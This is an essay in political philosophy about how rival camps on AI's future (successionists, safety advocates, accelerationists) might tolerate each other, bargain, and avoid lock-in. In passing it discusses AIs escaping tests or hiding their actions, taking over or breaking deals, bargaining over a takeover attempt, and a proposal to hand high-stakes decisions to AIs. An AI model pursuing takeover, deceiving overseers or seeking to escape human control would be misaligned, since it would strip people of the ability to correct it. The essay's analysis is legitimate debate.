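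Popper's offer to tolerate anyone who reciprocates has no species requirement, so an AI willing to leave humans alone could claim it. But he also raised a problem for Faggella's idea that the worthiest mind should steer the future. In another footnote, he imagined the wisest man taking power and deciding that the majority should rule instead. People who believe in rule by the wisest might say this proved he wasn't really wise, but then "wise" would mean "determined to keep power". Faggella would face the same problem if a worthy successor decided to hand control back to humans.

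### Votes, resources and violence

None of the three charges justifies taking away anyone's political voice. A camp that thinks its opponents are deadly can try to defeat them in elections, since losing an election doesn't count as losing a voice. The hardest case is a majority that votes to hand all power to an AI forever. Popper noticed the same problem with a majority that chooses a tyrant. But a constitution could require a second vote ten years later before anything irreversible happened. That would limit what the majority could do without silencing anyone who campaigned for the handover.

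Denying a camp any share of future resources is even harder to defend. A share endangers others only if its owner uses it to attack them or torment conscious beings, and rules against those acts would deal with the danger. Someone with a star's entire power output might secretly build a weapon, but that is a reason to inspect what they build.

Force is sometimes justified. Police can arrest someone stealing a dangerous model, for example. Bombing a data centre would require good evidence about that particular data centre, a failed attempt at diplomacy, and a convincing case that the attack would do less harm than leaving the machines running.

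Floyd's theory has a weakness here, because it lets people without official authority use emergency measures. She wants people to be able to defend themselves when the state fails to protect them. The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale used the theory to consider whether Black Americans could justly take exceptional measures, possibly including violence, against white supremacy, which she treats as a system of power as well as a set of opinions. In reply, Floyd added that such measures don't need to be likely to succeed, as long as they have a better chance than milder ones.

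A man who throws a firebomb at an AI executive's house could likewise argue that AI endangers everyone, the government has done nothing, and peaceful protest hasn't worked. If Yudkowsky is right that private attacks can't stop AI, the attacker would be wrong about his chances of success. But the attacker would be judging those chances himself, probably alone and in a panic. This is a good reason to leave force against AI developers to states and courts, even if Floyd's conditions don't strictly require it.

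### Belief, plan and means

People should argue against a professor who would welcome human extinction, but they should not exclude him from anything if he has no plan and no access to an AI lab. A plan would change this, because it shows what he intends to do and gives a court evidence to examine. If he writes down how he would steal a model, the police can investigate him before he gets access to one.

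Access can justify security checks even when a person has no harmful plan or unusual beliefs. An engineer who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, should face these checks even if she cares deeply about humanity, because someone could bribe or threaten her.

It is harder to know what to do about a successionist who has access but no plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people at a company could release a dangerous system, and 50 of them are successionists. Suppose also that one in 100 successionists would release it, compared with one in 1,000 of the others. Each successionist is then ten times as likely to release it as another colleague, but on average there would be 0.5 saboteurs among the successionists and 0.95 among everyone else.

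Dismissing all the successionists would therefore remove only about a third of the danger, and all 50 would probably have been harmless. If the company instead required approval from a second employee chosen at random, a saboteur would have about a one in 700 chance of drawing another saboteur. This works only if the second person really checks, but the company wouldn't need to know what anyone believes.

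Hiring people according to their beliefs has other problems. Scanlon writes in *The Difficulty of Tolerance* that a society with a religious qualification for public office couldn't count as tolerant or just. Barring utilitarians from AI work comes uncomfortably close to imposing such a qualification. Rawls accepts qualifications for public office that are reasonably related to its tasks, and the same standard would suit jobs in AI. A navy can refuse to give command of a submarine to an officer who says he would ignore orders, without asking about his ethical theory. An AI company could ask everyone whether they would shut a system down if the law required it. A successionist who honestly said yes could stay. People could lie in answer to this question, but they could also lie about their philosophy.

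A rule about jobs also wouldn't apply to an owner such as Elon Musk, even if the critics Torres quotes are right about his views. A limit on what companies may build would apply to both him and his junior staff.

### Giving the rule to the other side

One way to test a rule is to imagine one's opponents applying it with the same confidence. Rawls similarly asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own moral convictions.

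Under a rule that people whose values threaten the future may not work on AI, a safety advocate would exclude successionists. An accelerationist official would exclude safety advocates, since he thinks they are causing millions of deaths. A successionist who ran a lab would dismiss anyone who wanted to keep AIs under permanent human control. All of them could be sincere, and hardly anyone would agree to the rule without first asking who would enforce it. Torres quotes Sam Altman raising a similar concern about people in his own position, saying that if he weren't involved in AI, he would be asking why these people got to decide what happened to him.

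A better rule would bar everyone from training a model above a certain size until outside inspectors have tested it. Accelerationists would dislike this rule, and it would burden them the most. But they might welcome it if a hostile army were building the model, and successionists might welcome it if a company were building an AI to enforce human rule forever. Some people whom these limits would restrict have already asked for help creating them. Clark reports that senior figures at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed a statement requesting US support for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

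One objection to a rule that is fair to both sides is that one side may be right. A doctor and a quack can be equally confident, but it would be absurd to give them equal authority over a patient. If Bensinger and colleagues are right about superintelligence, such a rule could get everyone killed.

This is true, but it doesn't help anyone choose a rule, because the quack would say it too. Patients tell doctors from quacks by their licences, clinical trials and past results, which anyone can check. A camp that is right about the facts can often produce evidence that anyone can check too, such as a record of an AI breaking out of a test or hiding what it is doing.

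The objection is much stronger when proof might come too late. Nobody can run a trial of human extinction, so it would be reckless to do nothing until the harm was "reasonably certain or imminent". It makes more sense to require more evidence for harsher exclusions. A 5% risk of killing everyone is plenty to justify inspections or a temporary limit on training, but nowhere near enough to justify silencing someone who disagrees.

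Being right about values gives a camp even less authority over other people. Rawls considered a believer who says he wants no special treatment and asks only that everyone obey God. Rawls replied that even if everyone should obey God, it doesn't follow that any person has the authority to enforce his own interpretation of what God wants. The same reasoning applies to a utilitarian who is certain what would be best for the universe, and to someone who is certain what humanity must always remain.

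### How a list of forbidden values could become permanent

Governments have often banned opinions, but such bans tend to weaken over time, partly because the people who enforce them get tired, change their minds or die. Bans enforced by advanced AI might not weaken in this way.

Suppose a government makes a list of forbidden values, including being willing to let AI replace humanity, and tells the company with the most capable AI to enforce it. The AI reads messages, job applications and political speeches, and denies money, computing power and public office to anyone who seems to hold a forbidden value. People who criticise the list sound similar to people who hold the values on it, so they lose their influence early. After a few decades, everyone who could change the list agrees with it, and new versions of the AI are trained on a public debate in which nobody objects.

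That would be lock-in, and it could happen even if everyone who wrote the list meant well. Locke, one of the great defenders of toleration, would have put atheists on his list. People found out he was wrong by living alongside atheists who were good neighbours. If an AI had been enforcing his list since the 1680s, they might never have had the chance to find out.

Whoever writes the list also decides how many people it covers. A ban on wanting everyone dead would apply to almost nobody, but if Torres is right about the field, a ban on wanting posthumans to take over from humans would apply to many of the safety advocates who had asked for the list. Whoever controls the list could also keep widening it. As Baele and Thomson recount, Wæver warned in 1995 that people in power can always try to turn an issue into a matter of security to control it.

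Emergency measures against an idea are also unusually hard to end. Under Floyd's theory, the measures must stop when the threat has gone. Officials can see when a pandemic is over, but they can never be sure that nobody will think of an idea again, so the measures might continue indefinitely.

The legal scholar Fiona de Londras describes something similar in the fight against terrorism. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to make lasting changes to its criminal law. The UN also set up committees and offices with time limits, but it always renews them, and de Londras sees no prospect of reversing this.

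A supporter of the list could answer that extinction is more permanent than any list, so leaving successionists alone may be the greater risk. That is a good reason to forbid everyone from taking irreversible steps. Such a rule would prohibit launching an AI that humans couldn't switch off, or building one to enforce a single group's values forever. Enforcing it wouldn't require finding out what anyone believed.

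Reversible exclusions are easier to defend because any of the camps might be wrong. A company can reinstate an engineer it moved off a project for no good reason, and a government can lift a limit on training that proves unnecessary. Some of the damage will remain, since an engineer who spends five years away from AI may never catch up, and lifting a needless pause can't help people who died during it. An expiry date does little good if officials renew the measure out of habit, so they should have to make the case afresh, with new evidence.

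The excluded people need to be able to answer that case. An engineer who has lost her job can still write articles, vote and go to court, and a company under a training limit can lobby against the limit. Someone who has lost their political voice can't argue for getting back that voice or anything else they have lost.

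## Whether the camps could share the future instead

Limits on dangerous acts could stop any camp from winning by force, but they wouldn't settle what the future should contain. De Garis expected a war to settle it. The camps could try to bargain instead, since they want different things and there may be enough for all of them.

### Trading between moral views

People usually trade because they have different tastes or needs. In *Moral Trade*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2015) pointed out that they can also trade because they have different moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty, but eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. He agrees to give up meat if she gives 1% of her income to the poor. Neither changes the other's mind, but she roughly doubles what she does for animals,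 and he gets several hundred dollars a year to poor people by giving up something he will barely miss.

Direct opponents can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity that wants gun control. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. This can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. Each would then see the two original donations together as worth $500 to their own cause, so giving $2,000 to Oxfam is better if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to that cause. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, thinks that even supporters and opponents of abortion could make deals like this.

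Accelerationists and safety advocates both spent heavily on the 2026 midterms, and both want faster clinical trials. They could each withdraw $10 million from the next election and spend it on trials, though the agreement would need careful legal work. In 2012 a website called Repledge offered to match Democratic and Republican donors in this way, but it closed before anyone could trade, apparently because of doubts about election law.

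Ord thinks the biggest practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating bacon and that he wasn't about to become a vegetarian anyway. The second is harder to check, because even Paul may not know. Similarly, an AI company that agreed to delay a training run in return for a tax break might have been planning to delay it all along.

### A ten-thousandth of the stars

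In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) look for a bargain between humans and AIs. They expect digital minds to use resources more efficiently than people do, because software is cheap to run, quick to copy and able to think thousands of times faster than a brain. In one example, the energy that keeps a person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

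Shulman and Bostrom compare the split that Hendrycks attacked, in which AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%, to giving either side everything. A total utilitarian would consider the split about 99.99% as good as giving AIs everything. They guess that an ordinary person might consider it at least 90% as good as keeping everything for humans, because AI would make even that small share worth far more than today's entire world economy.

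The split does show whose interests utilitarians put first, as Hendrycks complains in AI Frontiers, but the humans' "sliver" is still huge. 0.01% of the 10¹³ stars in Bostrom's 2003 estimate is a billion stars, or one for every eight people alive. Each side can also accept a bargain for its own benefit, without putting the other first.

His objection is stronger once the bargaining is over, because a utilitarian who had won complete control would still gain a little by taking the humans' billion stars.

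Shulman and Bostrom agree that the hard part is stopping one side from trampling the other once the future is divided. Ordinary democratic rules might undo that division. If AIs could vote, they might soon outnumber human voters and rewrite property laws. If they qualified for a basic income, each payment might shrink until a person couldn't live on it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules we would accept for ourselves. For example, if people could copy themselves at will, we might make each person share their voting power with their copies.

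Shulman and Bostrom also suggest designing most digital minds to want to protect humanity. This sounds manipulative, and many people would object to parents who engineered a child to be devoted to them. They answer that programmers may have to give an AI some preferences, since it has no natural ones to leave alone. This is reasonable, but the desire to protect humanity would have to survive in every later generation of AIs, which other AIs would probably design.

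### When both sides gain

A simple model shows what a deal might be worth. Suppose the human-survival camp and the successionists each have a 50% chance of winning everything, and each values victory at 1 and defeat at 0. Under the deal, humans would keep the solar system and AIs would get the rest.

| Outcome | Value to the human-survival camp | Value to the successionists |
|---|---|---|
| They fight for everything | 0.5 | 0.5 |
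| They make a deal and it holds | 0.95 | 0.9999 |
| They make a deal, but AIs later take the solar system | 0 | 1 |

If the deal holds, both camps do nearly twice as well as they would expect to by fighting. The 0.95 figure is plausible for people who mainly want humanity to survive and live well, because one star can support a great many good lives.

If the boundary fails with probability *q*, the deal is worth 0.95 × (1 − *q*) to the human-survival camp, which exceeds 0.5 only if *q* is below about 0.47. Because *q* covers the entire future, even a small annual risk can push it past that limit. A boundary with a 0.1% chance of failing each year is more likely than not to fail within 700 years. The model slightly undervalues the deal because it assigns no value to the years before the boundary fails.

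The limit also depends on how likely the human-survival camp thinks it is to win a fight. If it puts its chances at 80%, it should refuse a deal whose boundary is more than 16% likely to fail. At 90% the limit is 5%, and above 95% it should refuse even a perfectly safe deal. Even if both camps were overconfident and each put its chances at 90%, each would still prefer a secure deal to a fight. Fighting might also ruin what they were fighting over. With a 20% chance of that, each camp would expect only 0.4 from an otherwise even fight, and the human-survival camp could accept a *q* of up to 58%.

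The successionists, or the AIs they support, would gain only 0.0001 by breaking the deal. A one in 1,000 chance of losing half of what they had would make that a bad bet, but somebody would still need the power to take it from them.

The humans in this example may also be asking for too little. With their figure of 0.9999, the successionists could give up a billion stars, but the humans take only one. Extra stars could act as a buffer, though nobody knows how much protection distance would give. In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said people often tell him they are confident that defenders would have the advantage in space, and that their confidence surprised him.

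### What could ruin a deal

The model works because the human-survival camp is easy to satisfy. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill describe a similar deal in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, published in August 2025, in which people with ordinary values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get the other galaxies. They think deals like this are much less likely when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. For instance, two people who worship different gods may find it harder to reach a deal with each other than with an environmentalist.

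A parent who only wants Earth left alone should therefore be able to reach a deal with a successionist fairly easily. A safety advocate who wants humanity's digital descendants to fill the galaxies would find it harder, despite agreeing with the successionist about much more. The best hope for the advocate and the successionist might be to fill the galaxies with minds they both value. In Forethought's example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise.

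Some people would also object to the other camp's project wherever it happened. Suppose the human-survival camp considers a universe full of AIs a harm in itself. A deal makes that harm certain, while an even fight has a 50% chance of preventing it. If the boundary is secure, the camp should still take the deal unless it considers the AIs' future more than 90% as bad as its own future is good. Mild disgust therefore wouldn't rule out a deal, but a conviction that the AIs' future would be monstrous might.

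A successionist could have the same objection if he expected humans to torment AIs inside the solar system. The camps could deal with that by banning such treatment on both sides of the boundary. Shulman and Bostrom want any compromise to include protection against extremely bad lives, and think that protection would be worth some sacrifice by humans.

A more basic problem is that successionists can't make promises on behalf of AIs that don't exist yet. If developers can't control what an AI wants, a successionist can't guarantee that it will keep an agreement. Some AIs might be impossible to bargain with. Carlsmith's talk describes "locust-like" values, which favour consuming resources as fast as possible for no further purpose. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to avoid a wasteful war, because the war would use up metal, but an AI with locust-like values would have no such reason,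 because it values using up resources.

MacAskill thinks people could make deals with AIs directly. He told Rob Wiblin in February 2026 that there may be a period when an AI has perhaps a 50% chance of taking over the world. If the world economy were worth a quadrillion dollars, an AI that valued every dollar equally would want at least $500 trillion to give up its attempt. An AI that preferred a sure thing, as most people do, might settle for far less, so MacAskill wants developers to train AIs to be cautious about gambling for resources. The AI would also have to believe the offer, but it can't sue anyone who breaks a promise, and it might suspect that the conversation is a test.

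Time is also a problem, because a patient with two years to live gets nothing from a treaty about galaxies that takes ten years to negotiate. Differences in patience can make trade easier, as Forethought notes, and successionists could offer to help with medicine now in return for distant stars later. But the patient can't get superintelligence early unless everyone else does too. The human-survival camp is also in a hurry, because it has to make its bargain while AIs still need something from people.

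Finally, someone could use threats to get a better deal. In Forethought's example, Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her some of his resources. Whatever Bob does, the world is probably worse by his standards than it would be without Alice. In the AI dispute, someone might threaten to create millions of suffering AIs unless the successionists gave up a galaxy. The people who care most would be the easiest to extort. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if bad outcomes weigh more than good ones, carrying out even a few threats could wipe out most of the future's value.

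Ord discusses a milder version, in which a man takes up eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. An AI company could announce a reckless training run for the same reason. Ord expects people to stop offering these payments if the offers do more harm than good. That would discourage the meat-eater, but it wouldn't help Bob, who never offered to pay anyone.

### Putting off the final division

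MacAskill would rather not divide up the universe yet. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he proposes aiming for a stage from which society could reach a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows a good education will keep her options open. His provisional list of requirements for this stage includes a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid wars, and a wide range of possible futures.

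Keeping humanity's options open should appeal to anyone unsure which camp is right. It also avoids the lock-in that a permanent list of forbidden values could cause. But it does not settle the accelerationists' main question, which is whether society should speed up AI to cure disease or slow down to become wiser. MacAskill raises this question but does not answer it in that essay. Keeping options open for thirty years would not help the people who died during those years. Someone certain that humans must always be in charge would also see little point in preserving the option of replacing them.

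Somebody would have to stop people from closing off the options, and anyone strong enough to do that could also close them off. MacAskill told Wiblin that he wants power spread widely, partly because a single ruler would probably have mistaken moral views and no equals to correct them. He would worry less about a coalition of democracies building superintelligence than about the United States doing it alone, though he admits that such a project is in "huge tension" with his wish to spread power. If each of five countries had an independent 20% chance of becoming a dictatorship, the chance that all five did would be about one in 3,000. The real risk is probably higher, because the same technology would tempt all five governments at once.

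The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who has worked with MacAskill, doesn't want to wait for long. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest post for Forethought, argues that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions once they are "aligned, coherent, and well-tested". The AIs' values would keep changing as they reflected, so this wouldn't make anyone's present opinions permanent, but humans might lose the option of taking the decisions back.

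### Decent treatment without surrender

Carlsmith's essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI" is about how minds with different values should treat each other. In one essay, Carlsmith separates two fears that people often combine, that AIs will kill everyone and take their property, and that AIs will gain power and use it for things humans consider worthless.

To show the difference, he imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans who love paperclips and fill their garages with neatly sorted boxes of them. Hardly anyone would think the government should stop them. They are also cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and through honest work they become so powerful that most of the universe will eventually be paperclips, though everyone else keeps a large and secure home.

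Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But he compares it to losing a race to settle empty land rather than to being invaded, because the distant galaxies don't belong to anyone yet. The right to shoot an invader in self-defence doesn't extend to shooting a rival settler for having a faster ship.

The same distinction applies to successionists. A successionist who would let AIs kill people is like the invader, while one who wants AIs to have the other galaxies and would leave humans safe at home is more like the rival settler, whom others can oppose without treating him as an enemy.

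Carlsmith thinks a tolerant society needs the power to defend itself, and he wouldn't tolerate torture or slavery, even on private property. He also wants people who care about love and joy to keep competing for influence, because a world could respect everyone's property and still contain no joy. But he would extend tolerance to some AIs. If programmers who could shape the future decided to consult all of humanity, he thinks they should probably also consult any AIs whose interests matter morally.

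The thought experiment is easier than real life because Carlsmith asks the reader to assume that the paperclip lovers will keep obeying the law once nobody can make them. People deciding whether to let AIs become that powerful couldn't assume this. He also argues, more practically, that before that point humans and AIs may for a while be evenly enough matched that both do better by cooperating, and that habits and institutions from that period might last.

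His views overlap with those of some people in the successionist camp. Faggella interviewed him for his series on worthy successors, in an episode called *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*. Such a successor could include humans.

### Bargaining with people you call murderers

People can still make deals with those they accuse of murder. Ord mentions people who think abortion or eating meat is morally equivalent to murder, but still expects many people with opposing views to gain from trade. Someone who thinks meat is murder should be willing to give up more in a deal than someone who merely dislikes factory farms.

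But the accusation changes how people see an offer, because nobody thinks a murderer deserves a reward for stopping. Suppose a safety advocate offers to support a shorter pause if AI companies accept inspections. An accelerationist who believes that every month of delay is murder would see this as extortion, because the advocate is demanding a concession in return for ending the killing sooner. A company that offered to slow down in return for legal protection would sound much the same to someone who thinks it is committing omnicide. Each side would feel that it was already owed what the other was offering.

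People accused of murder also have to consider whether they would be punished after a deal, and Holly Elmore has already imagined trials for AI developers. A developer who expects to stand trial has a strong reason to hold on to power, however good the terms are. Peace agreements sometimes include amnesties to get around this problem, but it would be hard to persuade supporters who had heard for years that the other side were killers to accept one.

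Nobody seems to have tested whether this language makes the AI camps less willing to bargain. The experiments on American voters suggest that it could, because people were more willing to break the rules when they expected their opponents to break them. Most people would expect that of someone they considered a murderer. A harsh accusation might occasionally help, since a company that fears a jury has more reason to settle, but only if the company believes that settling would end the matter.

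A safety advocate can tell a developer that his system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and an accelerationist can tell a regulator how many patients may die during a delay. Both can do this without calling the listener a murderer. That makes it easier for the listener to change course, because doing so doesn't mean admitting to a crime.
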